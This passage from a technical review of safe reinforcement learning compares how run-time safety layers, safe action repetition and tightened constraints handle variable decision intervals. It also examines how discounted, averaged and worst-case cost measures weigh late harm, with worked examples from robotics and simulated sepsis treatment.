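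The evidence doesn't support that conclusion in general. The standard controller's gains, 10.92 and 2.88, come from a design method that assumes continuous feedback. In the linearised equation, gains of about 6.7 and 1.7 would bring the same pendulum upright in two 0.4-second updates, without exceeding the motor's torque limit from any of the study's starting positions. The fixed interval fails with the original gains, but a controller designed for that interval could work.

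Another of the study's tests supports this. The researchers fixed the interval, kept the safety layer and let the agent learn only the input. The cart-pole stayed up at 0.32 seconds and the 3D drone at 0.302 seconds, both without overrides. The flat drone worked at 0.28 seconds, with overrides on 0.8% of decisions. Only the pendulum needed adaptive timing, because the safety layer took over on 81% of decisions when the interval was fixed at 0.40 seconds.

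Even there, the timing can't have varied much. If a policy averages 0.397 seconds and its longest interval is 0.40, fewer than 1% of its decisions can have used the shortest interval. Most of the benefit on the other systems probably came from learning inputs that work well when held for a long time.

### What the certificate covers

The study's formal guarantee, or certificate, concerns the backup controller. It assumes that the system follows its linearised equation, that the backup's command stays within the motor's limits, and that the command lasts for the shortest interval. Under these conditions, L doesn't increase from one decision to the next if the matrix

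P − MᵀPM

has no negative eigenvalues. Here P defines the Lyapunov function, L(x) = xᵀPx, and M is the matrix that turns the state at one decision into the state at the next. The researchers checked this numerically, and it holds for the pendulum, the cart-pole and the flat drone.

However, L combines the angle with other quantities, such as the speed of rotation, so the angle can rise while L falls. The researchers acknowledge that their certificate doesn't guarantee that the angle stays below its limit. For the full nonlinear equations, they prove stability only under continuous feedback and close to the resting position. For the pendulum, this region has a radius of 0.116, but a run can start with a speed of 0.5 radians per second, far outside it.

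The certificate fails for the 3D drone. The backup is stable only if it holds each command for less than about 0.037 seconds, but the shortest interval allowed is 0.04 seconds. At that interval, some errors grow by a factor of 1.19 per update. The classical trigger probably had no acceptable interval available, so its 0.040 seconds in the table is a weak benchmark.

The safety layer also has the blind spot from the pillar example, because it predicts the angle only at the end of the interval. Suppose the pendulum leans by 5.9 degrees and is tipping further at 37 degrees per second, and the agent chooses a torque of −1.8 newton-metres for 0.4 seconds. In the linearised equation, the lean passes the 8.6-degree limit after 0.1 seconds, peaks at 9.4 degrees, drops back below the limit after 0.3 seconds and returns to 5.9 degrees by the end of the interval. The layer's formula treats the acceleration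 as constant and predicts a final lean of 3.1 degrees, so the layer allows the command.

The study states that its method has zero hard violations by construction, which is more than the certificate proves. Its definition of a hard violation appears to count angles only at decisions, which would leave out this 0.2-second excursion.

Within these limits, the layer worked well in conditions the agent hadn't trained on. When the pendulum was 30% lighter than in training, the layer overrode about 30% of decisions, and the mean interval fell to 0.246 seconds. Under a constant disturbing torque of a quarter of the motor's maximum, it overrode 89% of decisions. Every run still finished. Training with randomly varied masses eliminated the overrides for the lighter pendulum.

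### An unscaled discount

The study lists γ = 0.99 for both algorithms and doesn't mention scaling it by the interval. The researchers used Stable-Baselines3, a library that applies γ once per decision by default, so the discount was probably unscaled. For the pendulum, the usual horizon of 100 decisions would then cover 5 seconds at the shortest interval and 40 seconds at the longest, so a penalty far in the future would count for less if the agent took short steps.

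Scaling only the discount could have defeated the purpose of the study, because the agent also receives its reward once per decision. With w = 8, a stable pendulum earns up to about 2 points per decision at the shortest interval and 10 at the longest. In a run that never ends, γ = 0.99 per decision gives totals of 200 and 1,000, which strongly favors long intervals. With a time-scaled discount at ρ = 0.2, the totals are 201 and 130, so the agent would do better to decide as often as possible. A designer who corrects the discount here also has to express the reward per second or raise w.

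### Ending an action when the state changes

Park and colleagues address the loss of feedback more directly, arguing that an agent that fixes a duration in advance can't react to unexpected events, which could be catastrophic in settings such as self-driving cars. They also argue that a fixed duration limits only the time that passes, while the right action depends on the state, which can change a lot in a short time when the environment is random.

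In their method, safe action repetition (SAR), the policy outputs an action and a region of states. The agent repeats the action at every base step until the state leaves that region, then makes a new decision. A simple region might include every position within 20 centimetres of where the action began. A robot moving at one metre per second would then hold its command for about 0.2 seconds. If something knocked the robot sideways, it would leave the region sooner and could respond at the next base step.

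This makes SAR a form of event-triggered control. The agent makes fewer decisions, but the software still has to sense the state at every base step to compare it with the region. The software could also use these readings to compute a cost that doesn't depend on when the agent makes its decisions.

Park and colleagues combined SAR with three policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, and tested it on eight simulated robot tasks from MuJoCo. Each task had a predictable version and three versions with different kinds of randomness. SAR's performance depended little on the length of the base step. SAR also outperformed the continuous version of FiGAR, which fixes each duration in advance, and Tallec and colleagues' DAU, which decides at every base step.

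These results show that ending an action early can improve the return, but not that SAR prevents harm, because "safe" only means that the state is still close enough for the same action to make sense. The agent learns its regions from the reward, and nothing excludes dangerous states from them. The trigger also depends on what the state includes. If the robot's sensors don't register a person in front of it, the state stays inside the region and the robot keeps going. A region by itself also sets no time limit, so a robot pushing against a jammed door could keep pushing indefinitely.

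### A margin that covers the whole interval

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, try to guarantee safety before an interval begins. Their agent treats a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each interaction, it chooses a treatment rule and the time until the next interaction. It can interact at most K times. The objective has no discount. The probability that the patient stays safe throughout treatment must be at least 1 − α.

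A function g(x) describes safety, with g(x) ≤ 0 meaning that the patient is safe. In the experiments, it depends on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues receive too little oxygen. The method leaves a margin at each interaction that is large enough for anything likely to happen before the next one:

g(x) + ℓ [b(exp(aτ) − 1)/a + c exp(aτ) W] ≤ 0

The expression in square brackets is an upper bound on how far the patient's state can move in τ hours. Here b is the state's initial drift, a is the rate at which a deviation compounds, c is the sensitivity to random disturbances, and W is an upper bound on the disturbances that accumulate over the interval. The factor ℓ is the most that g can change per unit of movement in the state.

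The required margin grows faster than the interval. Suppose lactate can initially rise by 0.5 units per hour, with a = 0.1 per hour, ℓ = 1 and no disturbances. A two-hour interval then requires a margin of 1.1 units, and an eight-hour interval requires 6.1. If the limit is 8.5, the agent may wait two hours only if lactate is at most 7.4, and eight hours only if it is at most 2.4.

If the inequality holds and the disturbances stay below W, the patient is safe throughout the interval. Each condition fails with probability at most ε, so an interval is unsafe with probability at most 2ε. Over K intervals the total risk is at most 2Kε, so setting ε = α/(2K) keeps it at or below α.

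This can require a very large margin. With α = 5% and K = 8, ε is about 0.3%. If the designer knows only the root-mean-square size of the accumulated disturbance, W must be about 18 times that size. If large disturbances are as rare as in a normal distribution, setting W to the mean plus about 3.4 standard deviations is enough.

The guarantee depends on valid limits for a, b, c and W, which nobody knows exactly for a patient. Wang and colleagues therefore propose estimating the margin from records of how far patients' states moved between two measurements. Like the robot's distance checks, these records miss what happens between measurements. If lactate rose and fell again between two blood tests, the two results would differ little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between endpoints is only a stand-in for the largest deviation during the interval.

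As a further simplification, the experiments used a constant margin, because one that varied with the state and the interval made training unstable. A constant margin supports the guarantee only if it is large enough for the longest interval the agent can choose.

### Results in simulated sepsis treatment

Wang and colleagues built a simulator from an intensive-care database and fitted it to one representative patient. The agent controls oxygen, fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. They trained four algorithms, two with safety constraints (CPO and PCPO) and two without, and ran each with both adaptive and evenly spaced interactions. With eight interactions and 500 test runs per method, adaptive timing raised the share of safe runs from 0.6% to 100% for CPO and from 4.6% to 99.6% for PCPO.

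With adaptive timing, the unconstrained algorithms reached only 25.8% (soft actor-critic) and 3.2% (TRPO). Their patients also had worse organ-failure scores than with evenly spaced interactions, while the constrained algorithms' patients had slightly better scores. For CPO, the average score fell from 8.15 to 7.85, but Wang and colleagues doubt whether such a difference would matter clinically.

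The safety figures are weaker than they look. They cover only the period from 20 hours onwards, although the theorem concerns the whole treatment. The lactate limit of 8.5 millimoles per litre is also lenient, since doctors consider anything above 2 abnormal and associate values above 4 with much higher mortality. The main comparison doesn't include a constrained algorithm that has adaptive timing but no margin, so it can't show how much the margin contributed.

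### What each method guarantees

| Method | Can it respond during a step? | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance | no | the backup doesn't raise L between decisions, for a linearised system |
| Safe action repetition | yes, at every base step | nothing about harm |
| Tightened constraint | only through the treatment rule chosen in advance | safety at every moment with probability 1 − α, if the limits are valid |

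If a person walks in front of the robot just after a decision, the safety layer from *Learning When to Act* has already approved the command and won't check again until the next decision. SAR can end the action at the next base step if the sensors detect the person and the change takes the state out of the region. A tightened constraint would have ruled out the long step, but only if the designer had allowed for people stepping into the robot's path.

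The tightened constraint has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but its practical version replaces the proven margin with a constant. The constraint also assumes that a treatment rule can respond to the patient's state between interactions, which would require continuous monitoring. If the rule only holds a fixed dose, the guarantee can still apply, but the limits have to allow for the treatment not responding to changes in the patient's state.

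A robot could combine a tightened constraint with a monitor. The constraint would set the longest step the agent may choose, and the monitor would check the sensors at every base step and brake if the robot came too close to something. The agent would still save computation by making decisions less often, but the sensors would have to stay on.

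## Which measures of safety cost keep late harm visible?

Even when a discount scales correctly with elapsed time, a serious accident can barely lower the return. Suppose a robot can save time by driving over a high kerb. The jolt breaks its brakes, and 30 seconds later it runs into a wall and does 100 points of damage. At ρ = 0.2 per second, the damage has a weight of exp(−6), so it lowers the return by only about 0.25 points. If the time saved is worth more than that, the robot gets a higher return by driving over the kerb.

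The designer chose a discount rate that gives almost no weight to anything half a minute away, so the crash adds almost nothing to the discounted cost, whatever the step length.

### A budget that permits the crash

Many researchers limit the cost separately instead of subtracting it from the reward. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out. The agent maximizes its discounted reward subject to

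E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

where cₜ is the cost at step t and b is the budget. With a time-scaled discount at ρ = 0.2 and a budget of 1 point, a policy may cause 100 points of damage with certainty, as long as this happens more than about 23 seconds after the start. It may even crash at 30 seconds and again every five seconds for ever, because the discounted total is only 0.39.

As with the loose crate, the agent also gains by postponing harm, and this delay is real rather than an accounting error. The delay helps if someone can use the extra time to stop the robot, but the agent gains just as much if nobody can. It would rather cause the crash in 30 seconds than cause a scrape now that does 1 point of damage.

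Applying the budget again in every state, instead of only at the start, helps when the robot can still avoid the harm. One second before the crash, the damage counts as 82 points, far over budget. But the robot with broken brakes first exceeds its budget about seven seconds after crossing the kerb, when it can no longer do anything about the crash.

A budget can also be on the wrong scale. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many safe-learning tasks state their limit as an undiscounted total per episode, and that the limit must use the same scale as the calculated cost. Suppose the limit is 25 points over 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99. A policy that spreads 25 points evenly over the episode has a discounted cost of 2.5. If the designer compares the discounted cost with 25, a policy can spread 250 points evenly over the episode and still meet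 the limit, and it can accumulate even more if most of the harm comes late.

In principle, the discount doesn't matter when the budget is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) relies on costs never being negative, which means that any possible violation, however late, makes the discounted total positive. It also criticizes positive limits such as 25, on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. In practice, an agent has to estimate its cost from samples, and an error of 1 point is too large to distinguish a cost of 0.25 from zero. A zero budget may also be impossible to meet if a person can always step into the robot's path.

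### When discounting is the right model

If a process has a constant chance ρ per second of ending, the probability that it is still running after t seconds is exp(−ρt). At ρ = 0.2, the average run lasts five seconds, and only one in 400 lasts 30 seconds. If the robot's runs really ended like that, harmlessly and regardless of the robot's actions, the correct expected damage would be 0.25 points. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* interprets its discounted value the same way, as the probability of arriving safely before a random deadline.

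This interpretation also gives the designer a way to choose the rate. If the robot typically works for ten minutes, the matching rate is 1/600 per second, and the crash counts as 95 points. A per-decision discount would instead imply, unrealistically, that every decision has a chance of ending the run, so an agent facing a crash could improve its odds of avoiding it just by making more decisions.

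Discounting is also useful because it keeps values finite even when a run never ends. At ρ = 0.2, a cost of at most 3 points per second adds up to at most 15 points. Without a discount or an end to the run, the total can be infinite for both a careful policy and a reckless one, so it can't be used to compare them.

Discounting also reduces noise. Suppose a robot crashes at random about once every 100 seconds, and each crash adds 100 points to the cost. The undiscounted cost of a 60-second run averages 60 points, with a standard deviation of 77. At ρ = 0.2, the discounted cost of an endless run averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 16. The noise is much smaller in points, which makes learning easier if the agent's present action has little effect on late crashes. But relative to the average cost, the noise is more than twice as large, so discounting doesn't make it easier to measure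 how often the robot crashes.

### Other ways to count the same crash

The simplest change is to keep ρ = 0.2 for reward and use a lower rate, ρ_c, for cost:

E[Σ exp(−ρ_c tᵢ) Dᵢ] ≤ b

where Dᵢ is the size of a harm and tᵢ the physical time at which it happens. At ρ_c = 0.01, the crash counts as 74 points. Running costs enter as an integral with the same weight, and the total doesn't depend on step length. The agent still gains from postponing harm, but much less.

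Using two rates makes the problem harder to solve. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* shows that when reward and cost share a discount, both depend linearly on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, with later visits discounted. The designer can then find the best policy efficiently by linear programming. With two rates, the visits need one set of weights for reward and another for cost. The weight on cost relative to reward, measured from the start of the run, also grows by a factor of about 300 in 30 seconds, so the best policy may depend on how much time has passed.

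Alternatively, the designer can add up cost without a discount over a fixed physical time T:

E[C(T)] ≤ b

where C(T) is all the cost incurred up to T. With T = 60 seconds, the crash counts as 100 points wherever it falls within the minute. A crash at 61 seconds counts as nothing, so an agent near the end of the window has a strong incentive to delay harm a little longer. The window therefore has to continue past the agent's last action by at least the longest delay with which an action can cause harm. A window of 1,000 decisions would not do, because the agent could shorten it by taking short steps.

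For a robot that works indefinitely, the long-run average cost per second is

lim E[C(T)]/T as T → ∞

*Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) studies the equivalent average for rewards in semi-Markov decision processes, citing Feinberg (1994) among others for the setting. This average is the expected total reward divided by the expected total time. If the robot repeats the same trip and crashes after 30 seconds every time, its average cost is 3.3 points per second at any step length. Averaging per decision would instead give 0.17 points with 0.05-second steps and 1.33 with 0.4-second steps, so the agent could make its cost look eight times lower by deciding more often.

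Uribe Muriel and colleagues show that averaging reward per move can change which policy looks best. One policy always wins a $1 game but takes 100 moves. Another takes ten moves and wins $1 only 60% of the time, losing $1 otherwise, yet it earns twice as much per move on average. Averaging safety costs over time can hide harm because safe time dilutes it. If the robot waits safely for 270 seconds after each crash, its average cost falls from 3.3 to 0.33 points per second, though it still crashes on every trip. If it crashes once and then operates safely forever, its long-run average cost is zero.

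A limit of b points per second is easy to apply to steps of different lengths. For a step of length τ, the software subtracts an allowance of bτ from the integrated cost, and the expected total of these differences over a complete trip must not exceed zero. *Optimal Nudging* uses a similar reduction. It fixes a guess for the average reward, solves the resulting undiscounted task with any standard method, and improves the guess.

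The designer may care only about whether a violation happens at all. Let ℓ(x) be a number that is positive when state x breaks the safety rule, here 0.5 minus the robot's distance in metres from the nearest obstacle. The probability of any violation within T seconds is

P(ℓ(x(t)) > 0 for some t ≤ T)

This probability is 1 for the robot with broken brakes, no matter when in the minute it crashes. The measure counts a slight breach of the safety margin the same as a collision, and it gives the robot no reason to be careful after its first violation. It also needs a finite T. A policy with a 0.1% chance of a violation per second has a 5.8% chance of at least one in a minute, and a policy with a tenth of that risk has a 0.6% chance, but over unlimited time both probabilities reach 1.

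Finally, the worst constraint value along the trajectory is

max over t ≤ T of ℓ(x(t))

The crash gives +0.5, because the distance falls to zero. If the robot never comes closer than a metre to anything, the value is −0.5. The sign shows whether the robot breaks the rule and the size shows by how much, but a brief violation counts as much as a long one of the same size. If the outcome is random, many safe runs can outweigh rare violations in the average, so the designer has to check the sign in each run.

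The table applies every measure to the crash at 30 seconds, and to the same crash if the robot drives more slowly and hits the wall at 50 seconds.

| Measure | Crash at 30 s | Crash at 50 s | Effect of step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, ρ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.005 | none with time-scaled discount and integrated cost |
| Discounted cost, ρ_c = 0.01 | 74 | 61 | the same |
| Undiscounted cost over 60 s | 100 | 100 | none if the software records harm within steps |
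| Average cost per second, crash on every trip | 3.3 | 2.0 | none per second, but large per decision |
| Probability of a violation within 60 s | 1 | 1 | can miss violations if checked only at decisions |
| Worst constraint value over 60 s | +0.5 | +0.5 | the same |

### Learning the worst case

An agent can't learn the worst constraint value by adding up costs. Let V(x) now be the highest value of ℓ that lies ahead from state x. It satisfies

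V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

where x′ is the next state. Control engineers call the calculation of such values *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, since it shows from which states the system can reach, or avoid, a given set of states.

Repeated updates with this equation can get stuck on a wrong estimate. Suppose the robot drives in a loop, always a metre from the nearest obstacle, so that ℓ and the right answer are both −0.5 throughout. If the agent's first estimate is +1 everywhere, the update gives max{−0.5, 1} = 1, so the estimate never improves. According to *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018), the undiscounted calculation therefore has to start from a particular initial estimate.

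Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used a discount to solve this problem and learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. For a fixed policy, their discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

Discounting works as if the run had a chance 1 − γ of ending at each step, in which case only the current value of ℓ would count. This makes the update a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ. In the loop, with γ = 0.9, the first update lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.85, and repeated updates converge to −0.5 from any starting point.

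But the discount also hides late violations. Suppose ℓ stays at −0.5 until an unavoidable crash N steps away, then jumps to +0.5 and stays there. The equation gives

V = −0.5 + γᴺ

which is positive only if γᴺ is more than a half. With γ = 0.99, the agent regards its state as safe until the crash is 68 steps away. At 0.05 seconds per step, that is 3.4 seconds before the crash, and at 0.4 seconds per step it is about 27. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the discount as an exponential of the physical step length, which makes the warning time the same for all step lengths. At ρ = 0.2, though, it is still only 3.5 seconds.

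With 0.05-second steps, a warning of the crash 30 seconds ahead requires a γ of at least about 0.9989. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst case, but learning slows. Reducing an initial error to a hundredth of its size takes 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and 458 at γ = 0.99. Training therefore usually starts with a lower γ and raises it.

Whether discounting makes the agent too optimistic or too cautious depends on the task, because discounting acts like a chance that the run ends early at each step. If the robot only has to avoid crashing, it counts as safe when a run ends before it crashes, so the estimate is too optimistic. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021), the robot also has to reach a target, so ending before it gets there counts as a failure and the estimate is too cautious. Hsu and colleagues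 prove that their discounted solution never includes a state from which the robot can't succeed, and that it misses fewer of the states from which the robot can succeed as γ approaches 1. The proof covers the exact solution, not a neural network's approximation of it.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the way Fisac and colleagues insert the discount as ad hoc. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) instead multiply each future constraint value by exp(−ρt) before picking the extreme one. This multiplication doesn't change the sign, so a late violation stays positive. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the corresponding update is still a contraction, and their numerical results closely match standard solutions. However, at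 ρ = 0.2 the crash at 30 seconds has a value of only +0.0012, and a run that stays safe for a minute has a value just below zero, so a small error in a learned estimate could reverse the sign.

A fixed time limit avoids the problem, because the calculation can work backwards from the end. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) therefore doesn't need a discount, although it notes that discounting can still encourage the system to reach its goal sooner.

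*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking many steps ahead instead of one. Its method takes the highest ℓ observed over a random number of steps, 100 on average, and only sometimes uses the learned value beyond that point. On a simulated humanoid robot walking on flat ground, this method gave almost 100% of the longest possible warning before a fall, compared with 22% for the discounted one-step method. When the researchers threw balls at a real humanoid, the figures were 74% and 14%.

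Chen and colleagues argue that the baseline does poorly because each update carries information about a fall back only one step, not because of the discount. To support this, they cut their own method's lookahead to one step. They describe this version as the baseline with γ = 1, and it did almost as badly as the baseline. But if they kept the method's other constant at 0.99, their equation becomes exactly that of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.99, and the test can't show whether slow learning or discounting caused the poor results.

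### A practical objection to γ = 1

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a safety monitor for robot arms that learn a task by imitating human demonstrations. A score h, positive when the robot is doing well, combines how visible, recognizable and graspable the target object is. The monitor then estimates the worst score ahead:

Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γ Q(s′, a′)}

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's next action. If Q is negative, the monitor changes the proposed action in the direction that raises Q. In tests with displaced objects, the arm succeeded in 20–25% of runs without the monitor and in every run with it, both in simulation and on a real arm.

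Ahmed and Begum use γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps and suits their tasks of 80 to 120 steps. They argue that with γ = 1, every state on a trajectory would take on the worst score ahead, so the monitor could not distinguish states near the boundary from clearly safe ones. For example, a failure scored −1 that is 100 steps ahead has a value of −0.37 with γ = 0.99 but −1 with γ = 1, the same as a failure one step away.

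This isn't a defect in a warning system, because a robot that is certain to fail in 100 steps is already in trouble. The objection is stronger for the recovery mechanism, which needs a slope to follow. But the mechanism needs a slope over actions, and the discount mostly adds one over time. In a separate test, the researchers had to add a training term that shaped Q around the demonstrated actions, which raised successful recoveries from 35% to 100%.

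The paper reports results only for γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, not for γ = 1. The monitor's score for separating safe from unsafe states differed by less than one point between the two values. The paper also describes the training labels in two ways, once as the plain minimum of future scores and once with the discount, so it isn't clear whether, or how much, the discount affected the monitor.

### Separating the safety limit from the task cost

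Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, discount the task cost but measure safety by the undiscounted worst case. Several agents together minimize the task cost while keeping a constraint c(x) at or below zero at every moment. If the best plan suddenly becomes unsafe, the value jumps, and neural networks approximate such jumps poorly.

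The *epigraph* of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. Wang and colleagues introduce a number z, a limit on the task cost, and define

V(x, z) = min over plans of max{worst future c, discounted task cost − z}

If V is zero or negative, some plan stays safe and costs at most z. The lowest such z is the cost of the best safe plan.

Suppose driving over the kerb has a task cost of 8 and a worst constraint value of +0.5, while the long way round has a task cost of 12 and a worst value of −0.2. With z = 10, the kerb route scores max{0.5, −2} = 0.5 and the long way scores max{−0.2, 2} = 2. Both scores are positive, so no safe plan costs 10 or less. At z = 12 the long way scores zero, so the lowest cost of a safe plan is 12. The crash rules out the kerb route whether it happens after 30 seconds or 300.

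However, the recursive version the researchers derive multiplies the whole future value, including the worst constraint value, by γʰ for an interval of h seconds. Their proof introduces this factor in a step marked as approximate. With this factor and ρ = 0.2, the kerb's score at z = 12 would be 0.0012 instead of 0.5, close to the long way's zero. Their convergence proof uses an update like that of Fisac and colleagues, in which a late violation can even change sign.

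This may matter less in practice, because training also compares the critic with undiscounted worst values from whole trajectories. Removing that comparison made the results much worse, while removing the training based on the recursive equation had only a minor effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on groups of two or three simulated particles that had to avoid obstacles and each other, and on simulated running robots whose joints were controlled by different agents. Compared with five other safe-learning methods, it had nearly the lowest task cost and the fewest violations in every scenario. In a test with two masses attached to springs, its values and actions stayed close to the known exact solution. A version that treated the constraint as an ordinary penalty gave values so far off that the researchers divided them by 20 to fit them on the same graph. Setting z too low reduced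 the task cost slightly but caused many more violations.

The experiments measured safety as the share of evaluation runs with any violation, so a late collision counted as much as an early one. They used 100 runs by default, and a policy with no violations in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The time between decisions varied, but the agents didn't choose it. In the particle tasks, the simulator covers each interval in a single jump, so a particle could pass through an obstacle between decisions without the simulator recording a collision.
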